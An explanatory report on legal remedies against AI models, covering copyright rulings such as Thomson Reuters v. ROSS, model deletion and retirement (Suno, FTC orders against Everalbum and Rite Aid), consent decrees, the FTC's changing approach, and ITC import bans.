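On September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, became the first appeals court to rule on AI training. It upheld a judgment against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had built a search engine for legal research. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026), a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for ROSS, each pairing a legal question with passages from court opinions. The contractor took many of the questions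 from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters' editors write for its Westlaw database. ROSS trained its system on the memos and advertised it as a rival to Westlaw. The court held that copying 2,243 headnotes for such a similar purpose was not fair use.

Commentators disagree about how far the ruling extends to chatbots. ROSS's system only found passages in existing opinions and wrote nothing, and Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case." Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reads the ruling as denying fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging, which would threaten nearly every large model. Copyright lawyers expect parties in the generative AI cases to test the ruling's reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond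 Westlaw Content Fight*. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger rule, which denies protection to wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea.

ROSS could not benefit from a narrow reading because it had closed its service in January 2021, more than five years before the appeal was decided. It blamed the cost of the lawsuit, so the suit took an AI product off the market without any order to withdraw it.

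If licensing markets weigh against fair use, copyright owners will find it easier to prove infringement but may struggle more to have a model destroyed. The New York Times, for example, agreed in 2025 to license its articles to Amazon for AI use. The deal helps the newspaper argue that unlicensed training reduces its sales. But under *eBay*, a publisher that sells licenses, like a patent owner that does, will have difficulty showing that money damages are inadequate.

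### What plaintiffs have asked for and received

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) counted 138 copyright suits against AI companies at the end of August 2026, up from 97 in March and 47 a year earlier. Few of the plaintiffs in the best-known cases have tried to have a model destroyed.

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and asked the court, under section 503(b) of the Copyright Act, to order the destruction of every GPT model and training set that incorporated its work. To show memorization, it attached examples of GPT-4 repeating long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI said that the newspaper had obtained them with contrived prompts. The court has since combined the suit with others by publishers and authors. In September, the Justice Department sided with the developers and argued that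 training on copyrighted text shouldn't expose them to broad liability (Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*). The news organizations have asked the judge not to rule that such training is fair use (Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*).

As of November 2, the parties were still waiting for a ruling that covers 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The damages could matter more to OpenAI than the request to destroy its models. The Copyright Act sets minimum damages of $750 for each infringed work if the owner registered it in time, so the minimum would be $8.1 billion if a court counted all 10.8 million works separately. It would probably count fewer, since the articles in a collection can count as a single work. OpenAI has replaced the models that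 The New York Times tested, so a destruction order would matter only if it covered their successors.

Music publishers led by Concord sued Anthropic in October 2023 over the lyrics of about 500 songs and asked for a preliminary injunction with two parts, neither of which would have taken Claude offline. The first part concerned outputs, and Anthropic settled it by agreeing to keep its existing filters against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. The second would have barred Anthropic from using the publishers' lyrics to train future models. Judge Eumi Lee denied it in March 2025 because the publishers had not made clear which songs it would cover, and she was not persuaded that the training was causing irreparable harm to their reputations or to the market for licenses. She was also reluctant to define such a market before anyone had decided whether training requires a license.

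The plaintiffs in *Bartz v. Anthropic* received the most money, but their suit had no effect on the models. After Alsup's ruling, Anthropic faced a trial over its pirated library. In August 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. The Final Column's *AI Copyright Litigation Tracker* (2025) lists four payments, the last due in September 2027, and Mills dates the court's approval to July 2026. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, but it kept its models. The court had found the library unlawful but the training lawful, so the plaintiffs had little basis for demanding that Anthropic destroy the models too. The settlement covers only past conduct and leaves authors free to sue over what Claude writes.

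Film studios suing the makers of image and video generators have focused on outputs. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, showing that users could get pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and the Minions by asking for them. Warner Bros. filed a similar suit in September, and the three studios also sued the Chinese company MiniMax over its video generator. In the Midjourney case, Disney and Universal asked for damages and an order barring the company from offering its image and video services without measures to prevent copying. Midjourney could satisfy such an order with a filter. Both cases were on the August list, and the studios do not appear to have obtained an injunction in either.

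Much of the reason there are no destruction orders is that a judge can issue one only in a final judgment, and the large generative AI cases have either settled or not got that far. A judge can order impoundment earlier, but no plaintiff in these cases appears to have obtained it against a model. Wilf-Townsend, writing in 2025, could find no court that had ruled on model deletion as a remedy. The main examples of its use, the Federal Trade Commission's deletion orders, came from settlements.

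### How Suno retired its old models

Suno generates songs from written descriptions. Warner, Universal and Sony sued it in 2024, alleging that it had trained its models on their recordings without permission. Warner settled in November 2025. In a joint press release, reproduced in Barchart's *Warner Music Group and Suno Forge Groundbreaking Partnership*, the two companies announced that Suno would launch licensed models in 2026 and that "the current models will be deprecated", or phased out, when it did.

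Suno launched the new models, called v6, on September 9, 2026. Its chief executive wrote that the company would retire its previous models as v6 rolled out (Shulman, 2026, *Introducing v6*), and its chief product officer, Jack Brody, said this would happen the same day (Music Business Worldwide, 2026, *Suno launches v6 AI music models*). Suno's *v6 FAQ* confirms that the company has retired every earlier model. It did so a little over nine months after promising to. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* stresses that the settlement had required the change.

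Users can still play, share and rework their existing songs, but the new models generate anything they add. Suno moved customers' personalized models to v6 automatically. It released the replacement as it withdrew the old models, so its customers had no gap in service, unlike Anthropic's in June.

A judge would have struggled to impose the same arrangement, because a court can forbid the use of a model but can't ordinarily make the two sides build a new one together. Brody said that Suno trained v6 from scratch on different data, including music licensed from Warner and other partners but none from Universal or Sony. Suno also agreed to share revenue with the labels and to limit downloads. Warner gained income from the model's successor, which a destruction order would not have provided.

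A company can retire a model without deleting its weights, and Universal and Sony are still suing Suno over the weights of its retired models. In August they added a claim that Suno had bypassed YouTube's protections against downloading, and Suno admitted in its answer that it had taken training audio from YouTube. If the labels win, a judge could order the old weights destroyed, which would not affect Suno's customers because they no longer use those models.

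### When destroying a model is proportionate

Wilf-Townsend wrote *The Deletion Remedy* mainly in response to the Federal Trade Commission's orders, which required companies to delete anything derived "in whole or in part" from unlawful data. He calls this a "no bad bytes" rule. Read literally, the rule would let the author of one 500-word blog post demand the destruction of a model worth billions of dollars. He calculates that Shakespeare's complete works, at about 1.2 million tokens, would make up 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens on which OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4.

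He accepts that deletion has advantages over fines. A company that pays for past violations but keeps the model can go on profiting from it, and a model that reveals private information or reproduces protected works goes on doing harm. He objects to officials justifying deletion as disgorgement, which means making wrongdoers give up their gains, because courts limit disgorgement to the profit from the wrong, whereas deletion takes the whole model.

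He proposes that a judge first estimate the model's value and how much of it comes from the unlawful data. If most of it does, deletion is probably appropriate. Two hypothetical cases show that this test can lead to very different results. In the first, a developer trains a general chatbot on 10 trillion tokens, including 200,000 pirated books of 120,000 tokens each. In the second, a start-up trains a small contract-drafting model mostly on a rival's database.

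| | General chatbot | Contract-drafting model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 10 trillion tokens | 5 billion tokens |
| Unlawful part | 24 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens |
| Unlawful share | 0.24% | 80% |
| Cost of retraining | $500 million | $2 million |
| Same share of that cost | $1.2 million | $1.6 million |

Destroying the chatbot would cost its developer more than 400 times the amount attributable to the books. For the contract model, the two figures are nearly the same. Counting tokens is crude, because a page from a good book may teach a model more than a page of advertising. But even if each token from the books were worth 20 times the average, the books would account for only about $24 million of the chatbot's cost. Wilf-Townsend argues that judges need only a rough estimate like this in the clear cases. Cases are harder when a developer further trains a lawful general model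 on a small amount of unlawful data that gives the model its commercial purpose.

Even if the share is low, Wilf-Townsend would also have the judge consider whether the developer knew it was breaking the law. He compares innocent developers to a landowner who unknowingly builds a few feet over the boundary. Courts often let such a building stand and make the builder pay for the strip of land, particularly if removal would be very expensive and the intrusion is small. They are much less lenient with a builder who knew where the boundary was. A developer who downloaded books from a pirate site is closer to the knowing builder than one who bought a data set from a supplier that vouched for it.

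The judge should then compare the harm of keeping the model with the harm of destroying it, including the harm to other businesses that use it. Continuing harm can justify deletion even when the unlawful data is a tiny part of the training data, for instance if a model reveals someone's medical records and nobody can stop it. If filtering the outputs or removing the data's influence from the trained model would solve the problem, the judge has less reason to order destruction.

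By this test, destroying Suno's retired models would be easier to justify than destroying most others. Suno told the court in 2024 that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, and the major labels own a large part of the music people listen to. The company has already paid to train a replacement, and few third parties would lose anything. Destroying an active model such as ChatGPT would be among the hardest to justify, even if a court decides that OpenAI infringed the copyrights in millions of articles.

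The possibility of deletion would affect settlements even if judges rarely ordered it. A plaintiff with a small claim could demand a large payment from a developer that stood to lose its main product, much as NTP did with BlackBerry's maker. Wilf-Townsend is less worried about this where the model owes most of its value to the plaintiff's data. A plaintiff who won a deletion order in such a case could fairly charge the developer a high price for permission to keep the model. A government agency can't easily make that bargain, so it might destroy a model that everyone involved would have preferred to keep.

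The test is hard to apply because a judge must estimate what a data set contributed to a model. Regulators faced much the same difficulty in putting a price on harm. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, a journal in which law professors discuss one another's work, notes that deletion appealed to regulators partly because it let them avoid that step. Kaminski also discusses Christina Lee's argument that some deletion orders resemble product recalls more than disgorgement, because they respond to what a model does to people. In such a case, the share of unlawful training data would be irrelevant.

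## Consent decrees and Federal Trade Commission orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has ordered companies to delete models or algorithms at least ten times since 2019, while no court has ordered a generative model destroyed for copyright infringement. The companies agreed to nearly all of the FTC orders. Settlement terms can go beyond what a judge would have ordered, and can remove a product from the market without proof that the company broke the law.

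### How a consent decree works

An agency or a private plaintiff often negotiates terms with a company before suing, then files the complaint and the proposed consent decree together. The judge checks that the terms are fair, lawful and related to the complaint, but does not decide whether the accusations are true, and the company usually admits none of them.

In a 1986 case about promotions in Cleveland's fire department, the Supreme Court held that a consent decree may give a plaintiff more than the judge could have awarded after a trial. The terms must still fall within the general subject of the complaint and serve the purpose of the law it was based on. A developer could therefore agree to destroy a model even if a judge would probably not have ordered it after a trial.

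Companies accept these terms to avoid the cost of a trial and a finding of liability that other plaintiffs could use against them. They can also negotiate deadlines and exceptions, which a judge who rules against them may not allow. Makers of drugs or medical devices have another reason, because they will need the same agency's approval for their next product.

If a company breaks a consent decree, the plaintiff can ask the same judge to hold it in contempt, whereas breaking an ordinary settlement requires the other side to sue again for breach of contract. Judges enforce what the decree's text requires, regardless of what the plaintiff hoped to achieve. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that a judge should not find civil contempt where there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order prohibited the conduct.

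Some decrees expire on a fixed date, and others end when the company has met a list of conditions. A company can ask the judge to change the terms earlier under Rule 60(b)(5) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. In the leading case, a 1992 dispute over a decree that required single cells in a Boston jail, the Supreme Court held that the party seeking new terms must show that the facts or the law have changed significantly and that those terms suit the new circumstances. A party that expected the new circumstances when it signed will ordinarily lose, so a developer could not easily escape a decree by arguing that AI had improved.

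### Halting sales to all buyers or to some

In June 2021, Philips Respironics recalled millions of breathing machines, most of them used to treat sleep apnea, because their soundproofing foam could break down and patients could inhale the particles. In April 2024, a federal judge in Pennsylvania entered a consent decree that the company had negotiated with the Justice Department and the Food and Drug Administration.

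Under the decree, Philips cannot sell new sleep apnea machines or other new respiratory devices in the United States until it meets certain requirements. It must hire independent experts to review its manufacturing and finish repairing or replacing the recalled machines. Philips may still service machines that patients already have and sell masks and spare parts. It set aside €363 million for the costs. The decree sets no date for sales to resume, and Philips was still working through the requirements in 2025.

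A similar decree for a hosted model would stop the developer from signing up new customers but let existing ones continue. That would protect businesses that have built the model into their work. This approach makes less sense if the model endangers people who don't use it, because existing customers could do as much harm as new ones.

The Clearview AI settlement restricted who could buy the company's facial recognition service, which matched a photo of a stranger against billions of photos collected from websites and social networks. Clearview sold the service to police and businesses. The American Civil Liberties Union and several Illinois community groups sued in state court in 2020 under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to get consent before they collect faceprints (measurements that identify a person's face).

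The parties settled in May 2022. Clearview agreed never to give most private companies and individuals nationwide access to its faceprint database. For five years, it also could not sell access to anyone in Illinois, including the state and local police. It had to let Illinois residents block searches for their faces and stop giving free trials to individual police officers without their departments' knowledge. Clearview admitted no wrongdoing.

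Federal agencies and police in other states remained customers. The settlement restricted Clearview's database of faceprints but did not take its face-matching algorithm off the market. Clearview could still sell the algorithm to businesses that supplied their own photos, though without the data that made the service valuable.

The nationwide term also shows that a settlement can go further than a court could easily order. An Illinois judge would have had difficulty applying an Illinois privacy law to sales between two companies in Texas, but Clearview consented, so the judge did not have to decide whether the law reached that far.

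### The FTC's powers and its route to court

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Section 5 does not mention AI, but it covers nearly every company that develops AI.

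The FTC can bring a case in its own administrative system, where an administrative law judge hears the evidence and the commissioners decide. The company can appeal to a federal appeals court. If the company settles, the FTC publishes the proposed consent order for public comment, usually for 30 days, before making it final. These orders generally last 20 years. A company that violates one can face a penalty of more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 FTC order.

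The FTC can also ask a federal court directly for an injunction under section 13(b) of the Act. Unlike a private plaintiff, it doesn't have to prove irreparable harm to get one before trial. The judge considers whether the FTC is likely to win and weighs the interests on each side. This would probably be the FTC's fastest route in an urgent case against a hosted model.

Until 2021 the FTC also used section 13(b) to make companies hand over their profits. The Supreme Court ended that practice when it held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the section authorizes injunctions but not payments for past conduct. Margot Kaminski suggests in a Jotwell review that some commissioners may have been developing model deletion as a replacement. Most of the deletion orders came after the ruling, which fits her suggestion, although the first two were already complete or under way.

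It is uncertain whether the FTC could impose deletion on a company that refused it. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, based this authority on the agency's power to order relief "reasonably tailored" to the violation. *The Deletion Remedy*, by Wilf-Townsend, argues that *AMG* does not bar deletion because deletion changes a company's future conduct and does not collect money for past conduct. No court has ruled on either argument.

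A 1946 Supreme Court decision would limit the FTC in such a case. The FTC had ordered a coat maker to stop using the name "Alpacuna," which suggested that the coats contained vicuña wool. The Court said that judges should generally accept the FTC's choice of remedy if it has a reasonable relation to the violation, but it sent the case back so that the FTC could consider whether adding a few explanatory words to the name would be enough. A developer would certainly argue that the FTC must likewise consider lesser remedies before ordering the withdrawal of a model worth billions of dollars.

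### Four deletion orders

The FTC issued its first deletion order in 2019, against Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm. The firm had collected information about more than 50 million Facebook users and built psychological profiles of voters. The next two orders concerned Everalbum's photo storage app and Kurbo, a children's weight-loss app owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. In December 2023, the FTC acted against the drugstore chain Rite Aid over its use of facial recognition.

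| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Other main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | It told users of a Facebook app that it would not collect identifiable information, then did | The data, and any work product, "including any algorithms or equations," that came from it in whole or in part | No misrepresentations about how it protects personal data |
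| Everalbum (2021) | It implied that it used face recognition only if users turned it on, but most users had no way to turn it off | Face data from users who had not expressly consented, and any model developed in whole or in part with users' biometric data | Express consent before using biometric data for face recognition |
| WW/Kurbo (2022) | It collected children's data without properly notifying parents and getting their consent | Data from accounts without parental consent, and any model developed in whole or in part with children's data from the app | $1.5 million penalty |
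| Rite Aid (2023) | It failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from a system for spotting suspected shoplifters | Photos and videos from the system, and any model derived from them in whole or in part | Five-year ban on facial recognition; Rite Aid must tell third parties that received the images to delete them and anything derived from them |

Wilf-Townsend's "no bad bytes" objection comes from the phrase "in whole or in part," but none of these four orders appears to have taken a widely used model out of service. Cambridge Analytica shut down in 2018, before the FTC filed its complaint, and nobody contested the order. Everalbum had closed its photo app and become Paravision, which sold face recognition technology to other businesses. Paravision said its newest model did not use data from the app's users, so it could delete the older models and keep selling the technology. The Everalbum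 order is the closest precedent for a developer that is still in business when it receives such an order, and the company handled it by training a replacement.

Rite Aid bought face recognition technology from two vendors and loaded it with pictures of people it suspected of shoplifting or other crimes. When a store camera recorded a face that seemed to match, employees received an alert. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid never tested the system's accuracy. In one case, employees stopped a Black woman after the system matched her to an image that Rite Aid had described as "a white lady with blonde hair." In another, an employee searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

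The order barred Rite Aid from using face recognition but did not restrict the vendors, which could keep selling the same system to other stores. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the system more than three years earlier. The chain closed its last stores in October 2025, with more than three years of the ban left.

The FTC included model deletion in 2023 settlements with the education company Edmodo and with Ring, Amazon's home camera subsidiary, and in settlements announced in 2024 with the antivirus company Avast, the telehealth company Cerebral and the location-data broker X-Mode. A 2023 settlement over Amazon's Alexa voice assistant suggests a milder approach. It barred Amazon from using certain voice recordings to create or improve products once customers had asked for their deletion, but it let Amazon keep its existing models.

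### Unlawful data and harmful use

In *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025), Christina Lee, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that regulators use the term "algorithmic disgorgement" for two different remedies, which she calls data-based and use-based deletion. Data-based deletion requires a company to destroy a model trained on unlawfully obtained data, whatever the model does. Use-based deletion requires a company to destroy a model that harms people, even if all the training data was lawful.

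Data-based deletion is meant to keep companies from profiting from illegally collected data and to deter them from collecting it. Lee compares it to the rule that keeps illegally seized evidence, and anything the police learn from it, out of criminal trials. Use-based deletion resembles a product recall. An automaker must recall a car with exploding airbags even if it followed every rule, and a regulator could similarly treat a model as defective without finding that its developer did anything wrong.

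No U.S. regulator has ordered deletion solely because of how a system was used. Lee sees the Rite Aid order as partly use-based and partly data-based. The FTC objected to how the company used face recognition and did not allege that it had obtained the images illegally. But the deletion term covered anything derived from the images, which did not necessarily include the system that produced the false matches. Private plaintiffs have gone further. Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI asked for the destruction of models both because the company had trained them on her son's conversations and because the chatbot was dangerous.

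Lee thinks use-based deletion is appropriate in some cases. Amazon once built a tool to rank job applicants, and it marked down résumés that contained the word "women's." Engineers corrected for the terms they knew about but could not be sure that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon abandoned it without an order. The tool's only purpose was to screen job applicants, so destroying it would not have deprived the public of anything valuable.

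Her main objection is that a large model has many uses. A company might build a résumé screener on a general-purpose language model, and the screener might discriminate against women. Another company might use the same model to summarize email, which harms nobody. If a regulator ordered the model destroyed because of the screener, the email tool would stop working too. Recalls are ordinarily narrower. When regulators traced injuries to Takata's airbags, automakers recalled only the cars that contained those airbags.

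She also objects that the harm may come from people's decisions. White residents were the largest group in the neighborhoods around 80% of Rite Aid's stores, but the company put most of its face recognition systems in other neighborhoods. Some employees took stronger action than the system recommended. Black and Hispanic customers would have faced more surveillance even if the system had been perfectly accurate. Destroying it would not have changed where Rite Aid chose to put cameras or how its employees treated people.

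In such cases Lee prefers an order aimed at the conduct. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued a tutoring company whose hiring software automatically rejected older applicants. The settlement prohibited age discrimination whether or not software was involved, so having a manager reject the same people by hand would also have violated it. When the problem is in the model itself, Lee wants regulators to consider correcting its outputs or training it further to stop the harmful behavior. She compares this to a recall in which the manufacturer repairs the product.

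These objections are strongest when one business misuses a model that others use safely, because the developer of a hosted model can cut off that business. They are weaker when the danger comes from an ability that any user can call on, such as detailed help with making a weapon, and no filter reliably blocks it. The email tool would still be useful, but nobody could keep it running without keeping the danger available. According to the review in Jotwell, Lee accepts that a recall-like deletion could be justified if the offense is egregious or the potential harm is very great.

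Anyone who orders a model destroyed would also need to know who depends on it, and the developer may not know. Lee describes how engineers sometimes run a "scream test," briefly switching off a shared system to see who complains. The June shutdown of Fable 5 worked as an accidental scream test, and customers such as Legion LegalTech complained within days.

### The change of course under Trump

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 instructed the FTC to review its orders and to seek changes to any that "unduly burden AI innovation." The first order the FTC set aside as a result was against Rytr, which sells an AI writing assistant.

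Rytr's writing assistant could generate more than 40 kinds of text, including customer reviews. In September 2024, the FTC alleged that the review feature could produce an unlimited number of convincing fake reviews and had almost no legitimate use. Rytr settled in December 2024 and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews or testimonials. The order removed the feature but not the model, and the rest of the product stayed on sale.

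The FTC canceled its order against Rytr on December 22, 2025. By then Andrew Ferguson, who had voted against the order, was chairman, and he and Mark Meador were the only two commissioners left. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the complaint did not describe a violation. The complaint did not allege that Rytr wrote deceptive reviews itself or knew that customers were publishing them, and it gave no evidence that consumers had been injured. The FTC also repeated Ferguson's warning that such cases risked "strangling a potentially revolutionary technology in its cradle."

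Section 5(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC reopen an administrative order if the facts or the law have changed or if the public interest requires it. Normally it must first send the company an order to show cause, which explains the proposed changes, and allow 30 days for an answer. A company that agrees to the change can waive this step, as Rytr did. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* reports that in 25 years the FTC has reopened only a handful of orders on its own initiative, nearly always to modify them. An order from a federal court is harder to cancel because a judge must approve the change.

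The FTC can use the same power to make an order stricter. In May 2023 it proposed changing its order against Meta to prohibit the company from profiting from the data of users under 18. The proposal would also have stopped Meta from launching new products until an outside assessor confirmed that its privacy program met the order's requirements. Meta fought the proposal in court, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted it. A future FTC could try something similar against an AI developer already under an order, without first filing a new complaint.

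Officials have also become less interested in deletion. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Meador telling a conference in March that people view deletion as "more extreme." He added that all options remained available but that "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem." The same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating service OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas over allegedly deceptive handling of users' data. The settlement prohibits them from misrepresenting their data practices but requires no payment or deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either.

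The OkCupid case might have been a good fit for model deletion. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Clarifai, an AI company in which some of OkCupid's founders had invested, had used photos from the dating service to build a database of faces. But the settlement does not bind Clarifai, so the company could decide what to do with any models it had trained on the photos. The FTC could have required OkCupid to ask Clarifai to delete those models, as it required Rite Aid to ask third parties to do. Lee notes that it is unclear what happens if a third party refuses, since it never agreed to the settlement.

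The FTC still brings cases against companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) lists several, including one against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC alleged that Workado advertised the tool as accurate for ordinary text but had trained it mainly on academic writing. The final order bars Workado from making claims it can't support but lets it keep selling the tool. Companies can easily comply with orders like this, because changing an advertisement is cheaper than changing a model.

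On July 1, 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement that would apply the law on deception to a model's answers. According to DiResta, the proposal assumes that consumers expect AI systems to aim for truthful and accurate answers. A developer might therefore deceive them by designing a model to pursue some other goal without disclosing it. Mistakes alone would not violate the law. A clear and prominent notice could protect the developer, but a sentence buried in the terms of service would not.

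Under the proposal, companies may also be deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's answers to comply with AI laws in Colorado and other states, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*. A developer could then face a federal complaint for doing what a state requires, although the notice might satisfy both the FTC and the state.

Critics object to the proposal on free speech grounds. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) argue in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself "the arbiter of truth." Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) compares the proposal to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress reduced the agency's powers. The FTC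 does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even a final policy statement would only describe how the agency reads the law, and the FTC would still have to prove deception in each case.

### Whether these orders could reach a large model

The FTC could bring a case over training data against the developer of a large general-purpose model. For example, a developer might promise its business customers never to train on their documents, then do so anyway. That would be deception in the ordinary sense and would closely resemble the Everalbum case. The usual wording of FTC orders would require the developer to delete the model even if the documents made up only a thousandth of the training data.

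The order might also reach later models. Developers often use one model to write training examples for the next, or to grade its answers, so a successor could be "derived in part" from the customers' documents without being trained on them directly. Read literally, the phrase could cover every model the company releases for years. A judge might find the wording too uncertain to support a finding of contempt, since a company could reasonably doubt that it applied to a model two generations later.

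The companies that accepted deletion had little to lose. Cambridge Analytica no longer existed, Paravision had a new model ready, and Rite Aid was not in the business of making models. A developer that earns billions from one model would be much more likely to go to court. The FTC would then have to defend deletion before a judge for the first time, probably against the argument from the Alpacuna case that a smaller remedy would be enough. That argument would be strong if retraining without the documents would produce nearly the same model, which is likely when they are a thousandth of the data.

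A settlement in such a case would more likely give the developer time to replace the model. The developer could delete the documents, train a new version without them by a fixed date, and then retire the old one. Customers would keep their service throughout, as Suno's did. The FTC would still show other developers that breaking such a promise could mean paying for another training run, which may cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

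A use-based case would be harder. To show that offering the model is unfair, the FTC would have to establish that its injuries outweigh its benefits to all users, which are very large for a model with hundreds of millions of users. The current commissioners went further in the Rytr order, emphasizing that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses. Later commissioners could take a different view, but they would still have to meet the test in the statute. The FTC would have a better chance against a single feature. For example, if a chatbot let users create fake nude pictures of real people, the FTC could argue that this feature's injuries exceed its benefits without weighing the value of the whole model.

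An FTC order would also have to be as specific as a court injunction. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order that required LabMD, a medical laboratory, to set up a reasonable data security program, because the order did not prohibit any particular act and no court could have enforced it. An order to stop offering a named model would be clear, so this requirement might push the FTC toward that more drastic remedy.

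FTC orders can also be slow. The FTC announced the Rite Aid case more than three years after the company says it stopped using the system, and seven years passed between the newspaper report on OkCupid's photos and the settlement. Most models are obsolete well before then. An injunction under section 13(b) could come much sooner, but the FTC has not used one to take a general-purpose model offline.

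As with most of these powers, an order would do little about copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. It could require the developer to ask others to delete their copies, as Rite Aid's order did, but deletion would depend on their cooperation, and a developer that posted the weights publicly might not know who has them.

A change of administration can undo some orders but not others. Rytr was free to offer its review feature again a year after agreeing to drop it, but a company that had destroyed its model's weights in the month Rytr agreed would have had to train the model again.

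## Import bans by the International Trade Commission

Any company with an American patent can start a case at the U.S. International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency that can bar imports infringing a patent, copyright or trademark. In 2023 it barred some Apple Watches. The Commission could probably bar an AI model only if the model was imported inside a physical object.

### How a Section 337 case works

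Section 337 of the Tariff Act of 1930 makes it unlawful to import infringing goods or sell them after import, and also covers other unfair acts, such as the theft of trade secrets. After a company files a complaint, the Commission normally decides within 30 days whether to investigate. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and makes an initial ruling, which the commissioners can adopt, change or reverse. Hearings typically take place within nine months and final decisions within 16, according to Practical Law's *Expert Q&A on AI and Section 337 Investigations* (2025), an interview with two lawyers who practice before the Commission. The Commission can also issue a temporary order within about three to five months, but it seldom does.

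The complainant must show that someone imported the product or sold it for import, and a single sample is enough. The complainant must also show infringement, which the Commission judges under ordinary patent or copyright law.

The third requirement, a domestic industry, has no equivalent in court. The complainant must have made significant investments in American plant, equipment, labor or capital, or substantial investments in engineering, research or licensing. The investment must relate to a product that uses the patent. Foreign companies can meet the test if they do enough work in the United States.

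If the complainant wins, the Commission can issue three kinds of order.

| Order | Whom it binds | What it stops | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited exclusion order | Companies named in the case | Import of their infringing goods | Customs officers |
| General exclusion order | Everyone | Import of all infringing goods of that type, whoever makes them | Customs officers |
| Cease-and-desist order | A named company | Usually, sale of infringing goods already in the country | The Commission, with penalties of up to $100,000 a day or twice the goods' value, whichever is greater |

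To get a general order, the complainant must also show that companies could easily evade a limited one, or that infringement is widespread and the sources are hard to identify.

Before issuing any of these orders, the Commission must consider the effects on public health and welfare, competition, American production of similar goods, and consumers. It has very rarely refused an order for these reasons. In 1984 it declined to block imported hospital beds for burn patients because the American manufacturer could not supply enough of them. More often it softens the order. In 2021 it barred a Korean company's electric-car batteries for ten years but let Ford keep receiving parts for four years and Volkswagen for two, to give them time to find other suppliers.

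The president then has 60 days to reject the order on policy grounds, a power now delegated to the U.S. Trade Representative. Rejections are rare. In 2013 the Obama administration rejected an order that Samsung had won against older iPhones and iPads, the first rejection since 1987.

Patent owners value the Commission partly because it does not apply the *eBay* test, under which courts usually award money rather than an injunction to a patent owner that sells no competing product. The Federal Circuit held in 2010 that *eBay* does not govern the Commission because Congress made exclusion the normal remedy in Section 337 cases. The Commission cannot award damages, so many patent owners also sue in court. If both cases involve the same patents, the accused company can have the lawsuit paused until the Commission finishes.

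### The Apple Watch

Masimo, a California maker of medical monitors, holds patents on wearable devices that measure blood oxygen by shining light into the skin. Apple added a similar feature to its watch in September 2020, and Masimo complained to the Commission in June 2021. On October 26, 2023, after a 26-month investigation, the Commission found that Apple had violated Section 337 and issued a limited exclusion order and a cease-and-desist order.

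Masimo had not finished its own watch when it filed the complaint, and it relied on prototypes to show a domestic industry. The appeals court accepted them. It also let Masimo count money spent on earlier prototypes that did not use the patents, because that work led directly to ones that did, as Judge Stark explained in *Apple Inc. v. ITC* (2026). The test applies to the industry as it stood on the day of the complaint, so Apple's objection that Masimo later sold very few of the watches and then stopped offering them to consumers did not matter. Under the same rule, an AI start-up with a working prototype and a patent might be able to bring a case against a much larger company.

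The import ban on some Apple Watches took effect on December 26, 2023, after the president's 60-day review period ended. The Federal Circuit paused it the next day, according to VATupdate's *Redesigned Apple Watches not subject to import ban, US Customs says* (2024).

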